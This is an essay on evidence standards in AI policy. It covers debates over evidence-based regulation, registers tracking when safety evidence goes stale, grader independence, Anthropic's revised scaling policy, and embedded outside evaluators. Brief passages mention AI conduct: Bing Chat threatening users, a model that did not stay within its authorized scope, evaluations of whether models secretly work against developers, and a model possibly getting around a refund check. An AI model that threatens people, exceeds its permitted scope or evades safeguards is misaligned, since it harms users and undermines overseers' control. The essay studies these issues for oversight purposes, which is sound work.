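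Some people hold that strong measures need strong evidence. California Governor Gavin Newsom took this view in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, saying that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

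Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many have received money from companies that regulation would affect. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

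Casper and colleagues add that a disaster can follow a long run of good results. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth. By the formula for clean runs, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the record was not good evidence of safety.

They therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, which can produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

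People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on a policy if their estimates fall on the same side of its evidence threshold. Suppose a danger, if real, would cause $1 billion of harm. A ban that prevents all of it costs $500 million, and a reporting rule that gives the government a one in ten chance of preventing it costs $5 million. The ban is worthwhile if the danger is more than 50% likely to be real, and the reporting rule is worthwhile if it is more than 5% likely. Someone who thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real and someone who thinks it is 40% likely should both support the reporting rule and oppose the ban.

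But Casper and colleagues overstate the case when they call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" compared with the risks. A report is useful only if somebody reads it and can act on it. If the rule had only a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the harm, it would save at most $1 million on average and wouldn't be worth its cost. The same calculation can also justify a strong measure without strong evidence. If the possible harm were $50 billion, the ban would be worthwhile at a probability of just over 1%.

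The two camps have moved closer together. By 2025, leading supporters of evidence-based policy also wanted governments to generate evidence, for instance by requiring companies to disclose test results and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. They recommended deciding in advance which findings should lead to which responses, so that people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes where AI researchers agree, also calls for developers to report information useful for research on AI risks. Most of the remaining dispute is about whether to restrict AI before the evidence is strong.

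The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think drastic restrictions would make matters worse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for reducing uncertainty and for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes their view that estimates of AI risk have no foundation like the accident records used to set insurance prices. Narayanan and Kapoor favor measures that protect democratic institutions, build the skills needed for defense, or do good however AI develops, as well as some that assume people will keep control of AI.

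They are right that a figure such as "a 12% risk of catastrophe" looks more precise than the evidence allows. But decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. A government that turns down a $10 million measure against a $1 billion harm acts as if the measure had less than a 1% chance of preventing it. Resilience is also a poor defense against a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to recover. Most of the measures on their list would still be useful if their view of AI is wrong, but the ones that assume human control might not be.

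Kapoor has since argued against "extraordinary" government interventions. According to Stephen Downes, who disagrees with him, Kapoor's argument is that such interventions restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass normal government procedures. These objections are partly about fairness and legitimacy, so better forecasts wouldn't fully answer them.

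### Agreeing on an action for different reasons

People sometimes agree on a policy for opposite reasons. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, argues that their policy conclusions may be correct precisely because it isn't one. If opponents can quickly get better at attacking, the paper argues, it is especially important not to slow down defense.

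Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized", because the parties agree on what to do without agreeing on the theory behind it. Stix and Maas give the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies supported. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

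In AI policy, they suggest that people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI could work together on military uses of AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse. One person might want researchers to be careful about publishing because criminals could use the results today, and another because the same habits will matter more when systems are more powerful. They can support the same rule without first convincing each other.

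Stix and Maas also think a united group has more influence on governments. They point to the scientists who opposed missile defense systems and helped bring about a 1972 treaty limiting them, and contrast them with nanotechnology researchers, whose public quarrel in 2003 left a simplistic picture of their field. These few examples make the claim plausible, but they can't show that unity caused the difference in outcomes.

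Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. They can break down without warning, because the parties haven't worked out where their reasons diverge. The refund company's managers agree on the cap, but if somebody proposes doubling it, the one who says 10% may accept and the one who says 50% may refuse. An early agreement can also end a conversation that would have led to a better policy. The managers might stop investigating how much fraud the agent misses, even though the answer could show that one of them is badly wrong.

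An agreement can also be too vague to settle anything. Many organizations have endorsed "responsible AI" while disagreeing about what it requires. If the two managers agree only to "use the agent carefully", they will still have to decide whether it may pay a $200 refund. They need to agree on the largest refund it may pay, the monthly total at which it must stop, and who handles the requests it can't pay.

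## When to reopen a decision and who should check it

The refund company's managers can agree on every detail of the cap and still find that it no longer makes sense six months later. Their evidence comes from one version of the agent, with a particular set of tools and permissions, and from customers who behaved in a particular way. Any of these can change without anyone reopening the decision.

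### How a sound decision goes out of date

Pan and colleagues say that evidence of reliability is valid only while the operating conditions stay materially the same. In their example, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed, and a test from before the procedure changed would not have revealed the problem.

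Growth in use can also be a reason to reopen a decision. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests will happen about once a decade at 10,000 requests a year, but about ten times a year at a million requests a year. An incident can reveal that the original decision was less sound than it seemed. For example, an employee might discover that the agent has been issuing store credit, which doesn't count toward the cap.

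A rough calculation shows how quickly evidence can lose its value. For small refunds, the managers put the chance that the agent is dependable at 0.82, and the threshold is 0.63. Suppose each model update has a 15% chance of changing the agent so much that the old tests are no longer informative, and that the managers would then put the chance at 0.5. After n updates without a retest, the probability is:

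0.5 + 0.32 × 0.85ⁿ

The probability is still 0.64 after five updates but falls to 0.62 after six, so the company should retest before relying on the sixth. If it had instead let the agent handle every refund, with a probability of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.86, a single update would have reduced the probability to 0.84, which is below the threshold. Evidence goes out of date after fewer updates when the probability starts close to the threshold.

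### Recording what the evidence depends on

To notice when this happens, the company needs a record of what it tested. Srivastava proposes a register with an entry for each piece of evidence. The refund company might write:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The payment software stops the agent at its monthly total |
| System tested | The model version, instructions, permissions and payment software in use on 3 November |
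| Evidence | The software blocked all 60 attempts to exceed the total, so the failure rate is probably below 5% |
| Assumption | The agent has no other way to pay customers |
| Events that require a retest | Any change to the payment software or the agent's permissions |
| Review date | 1 February |
| Person responsible | Head of payments |

The company needs a review date as well as a list of events that trigger a review, because some changes, such as fraudsters learning a new trick, happen unannounced. Under Srivastava's rules, permission to use a system can't outlast the evidence it depends on. For the most serious risks, he suggests monthly retests of safeguards and a 90-day limit on each permission, though these figures are only illustrations.

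### Retesting only what a change affects

If every change invalidated all the evidence, a company that edited its agent's instructions each week would never finish testing. Srivastava therefore proposes that a change should affect only the evidence that depends on it:

| How much the evidence depends on the changed part | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
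| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If the evidence needs a retest, the company can't use it for new decisions but may continue an existing use until a deadline.

Srivastava applies the table to an invented refund agent with four pieces of evidence. A major model update invalidates one, requires a retest of another and a review of a third, and does not affect the fourth. The invalidated evidence had supported the claim that the payment system blocks oversized refunds whatever the model does. Srivastava lists the model as critical to this evidence. Someone could reasonably argue that the model hardly matters because the check runs outside it, in which case a major update would require only a review. But a more capable model might find a way around the check. The result depends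 heavily on who fills in the register and how well they understand the system.

Forgotten dependencies are a greater danger. Evidence with no listed dependencies must be retested after any change larger than a patch, but this rule doesn't cover evidence with an incomplete list. Small changes can also add up. If each patch raises the agent's failure rate by 3%, 24 patches will double it without ever triggering a review of evidence that depends only "somewhat" on the patched part. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and suggests that companies limit the total change.

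Nobody has tested the proposal on a real system. A company that tries it should also retest a random sample of the evidence the table marks as unaffected. If those tests often give different results, the list of dependencies is wrong.

### Choosing the triggers in advance

Managers who wait for trouble before deciding what counts as trouble will be tempted to explain it away. Srivastava suggests default responses that a company can adopt beforehand:

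| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Serious harm gets past the safeguards | Stop the system until someone has reviewed it |
| A safeguard fails a retest | Refer the decision to a higher authority, or stop the system if nothing else prevents the harm |
| Near misses keep happening | Fix the cause and retest |
| Reviewers can't keep up with the alerts | Refer the decision to a higher authority |

A repair changes the system too, so the company has to test the repaired version before relying on it.

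Triggers that depend on a count need more thought, because chance alone can set them off. Suppose the refund company checks 500 random payments a month and reopens the decision if it finds ten or more errors. If the agent's error rate has risen to 3%, the company has about a 93% chance of noticing within a month. If the rate is 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% in any month, but over 12 checks a year, there would be at least one false alarm in about a third of years. The first alarm should therefore lead to tighter limits and a larger sample. Two alarms in a row would justify withdrawing the agent, because at a 1% error rate they would happen only about once in 1,000 pairs of months.

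### When the party that benefits sets the standard

The main danger of pragmatic standards is that the people who gain from a decision may set the threshold, define the purpose and grade the result. Suppose the refund company's operations manager earns a bonus on the savings from full deployment, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.82 against a threshold of 0.86. If he reduces the estimated loss from an undependable agent from 600 to 400, the threshold falls to 0.80 and the agent passes. He could also count ambiguous refunds as correct, or decide that the agent's purpose is to pay customers quickly. Abuse is hard to prove because each of these might be an honest judgement.

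The usual reply is that companies can fix their standards in advance and have other people check them, but a manager could still choose a low threshold at the start. So someone without a stake in the savings needs to review the standard as well as the result.

The choice of grader can also change the decision. Once the cap is available, full deployment requires a probability of about 0.95 that the agent is dependable. Suppose the company runs the trial described earlier, which catches 80% of undependable agents and wrongly fails 5% of dependable ones. If an independent team grades the trial, a pass raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.96, which is enough. If the operations team grades it and explains away half of all failures, a pass raises the probability only to 0.88, so the company should keep the cap.

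Srivastava distinguishes four levels of independence: the team that built the system, a separate team under the same boss, a department that reports to somebody else, and an outside party with no commercial interest in the outcome. The refund company could use its internal auditors, who are at the third level. The head of fraud prevention would be less suitable, because she might want to keep her staff.

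### Independent checks in alignment research

AI safety research often lacks such checks. In a pilot study from July 2026, Navaie read ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to disprove its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of alignment papers that cite one is 0 to 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, so researchers seem more willing to admit doubts about their work than to have someone else test it.

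The study is small, and only one person classified the papers. The interval doesn't account for any mistakes he made. The method also misses replications by other researchers after a paper appeared. Navaie is preparing a larger study with at least 30 papers and a second reader.

He also proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research. Researchers would publish their methods and data, report failures and conflicts of interest, match their claims to their evidence, and have outsiders try to disprove major safety claims. They would also preserve their materials, invite attacks on their methods, list what they don't know, and state which decisions their results can support. An exploratory paper would have to meet only a few of these requirements, while a claim used to justify deployment would have to meet nearly all. Researchers could share dangerous material with trusted reviewers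 instead of publishing it, if a committee with an outside member approved. The code is meant to make claims easier to check, and following it does not certify that a system is safe.

Researchers could follow such a code on paper and ignore its purpose, so Navaie recommends choosing some claims at random for independent testing. Random checks deter empty claims only if failing one has serious consequences. If a journal tests one claim in ten, for example, an author who is caught must lose more than nine times what he would gain if the claim went untested.

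So far, there is evidence only that people can apply the code's scoring rules fairly consistently. Navaie's team scored eight well-known papers, and a second person scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. Navaie writes that independent verification scored "near zero" in every group of papers, but his figures average about 0.6 out of 2, so some papers had made partial efforts. The code is a reasonable proposal, but its benefits are unknown because he has not yet tested whether papers with higher scores hold up better, or whether research improves when a journal or funder adopts the code.

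Getting companies to adopt the code is another problem, because if only one company follows it, that company takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie suggests that journals, funders and regulators should require it. Funders could also spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic faced the same competitive pressure over its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in 2023. The policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk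 was low, but the results weren't enough to establish that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic added that governments had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes two further arguments from the company. The first is that less careful developers might take the lead if Anthropic paused while others continued. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one could force a costly pause.

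The new policy keeps existing safeguards. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces reports on overall risk every three to six months and public safety goals, which aren't binding.

Critics objected to both the change and the new policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* examined whether Anthropic had broken its promises, and his follow-up post said it had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. He called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense by one of the people involved, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that the old one was easy to read as binding. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic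 is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that it will be "grading its own homework". They still think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep.

Anthropic's reasons are not equally strong. Its tests are ambiguous, but that supports clearer thresholds or a cautious default as much as it supports dropping the pledge. The argument about competitors concerns how much good a pause would do. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and pausing a safe model would do 50. If pausing prevents all the harm from a disaster, Anthropic should continue only if it is at least 95% sure that its model is safe. If competitors would cause nine-tenths of that expected harm anyway, the threshold falls to 67%. This reasoning is sound if the figures are right, but outsiders can't easily check them, Anthropic benefits from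 the conclusion, and every competitor can use the same argument.

### Learning from evidence or giving in to pressure

OpenAI revised a decision in the other direction. In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Outsiders have more reason to believe that evidence drove this decision, because it concerned the model's own behavior and went against OpenAI's interest in selling the product. But they can't inspect the tests or tell whether OpenAI had set a pass mark beforehand.

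A decision may cost a company less than expected. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One day's price can move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. It also matters exactly what a company has paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is different from delaying training.

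Anthropic therefore slowed down voluntarily nine months after dropping its pledge. This suggests that a company can act cautiously without a binding promise, though nobody could have made Anthropic slow down if it had chosen not to. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders can judge that decision only if they know what progress Anthropic requires.

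The direction of a company's revisions over time is also informative. If evidence alone drove them, outsiders shouldn't be able to predict whether the next one will be stricter or looser. If stricter and looser revisions were equally likely, six looser ones in a row would happen by chance once in 64 times. Anthropic's record is mixed. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version also allowed this when a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But version 3.0 added a category for sabotage by AI systems, and its risk reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

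A dated record of the original standard makes such comparisons possible. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of a February goal to build an internal method that finds weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as participants in its public reward program do. Anthropic reported that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Setting the standard in advance was good practice, but Anthropic also designed the comparison and graded the result.

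### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

The first company Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet Srivastava's definition of the highest level of independence.

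On 15 October, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with six METR employees. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legal communications and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic removed too much. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR was then the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

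OpenAI's arrangements began with a dispute over why it dismissed three employees in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the stated reason was mishandling sensitive information, but two of the employees believed it was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes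 it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised, because OpenAI grants it according to each evaluation's needs.

These are improvements on companies checking themselves, but access alone doesn't make a test informative. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators and companies said that current methods are far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Readers also depend on what evaluators are allowed to publish, and Anthropic redacted the key data from METR's November report.

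Anthropic compares its arrangement to placing government examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners have legal powers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. As long as the arrangements are voluntary, a company can release a model that its evaluators consider unsafe, although the evaluators may be able to tell the public why they disagree.
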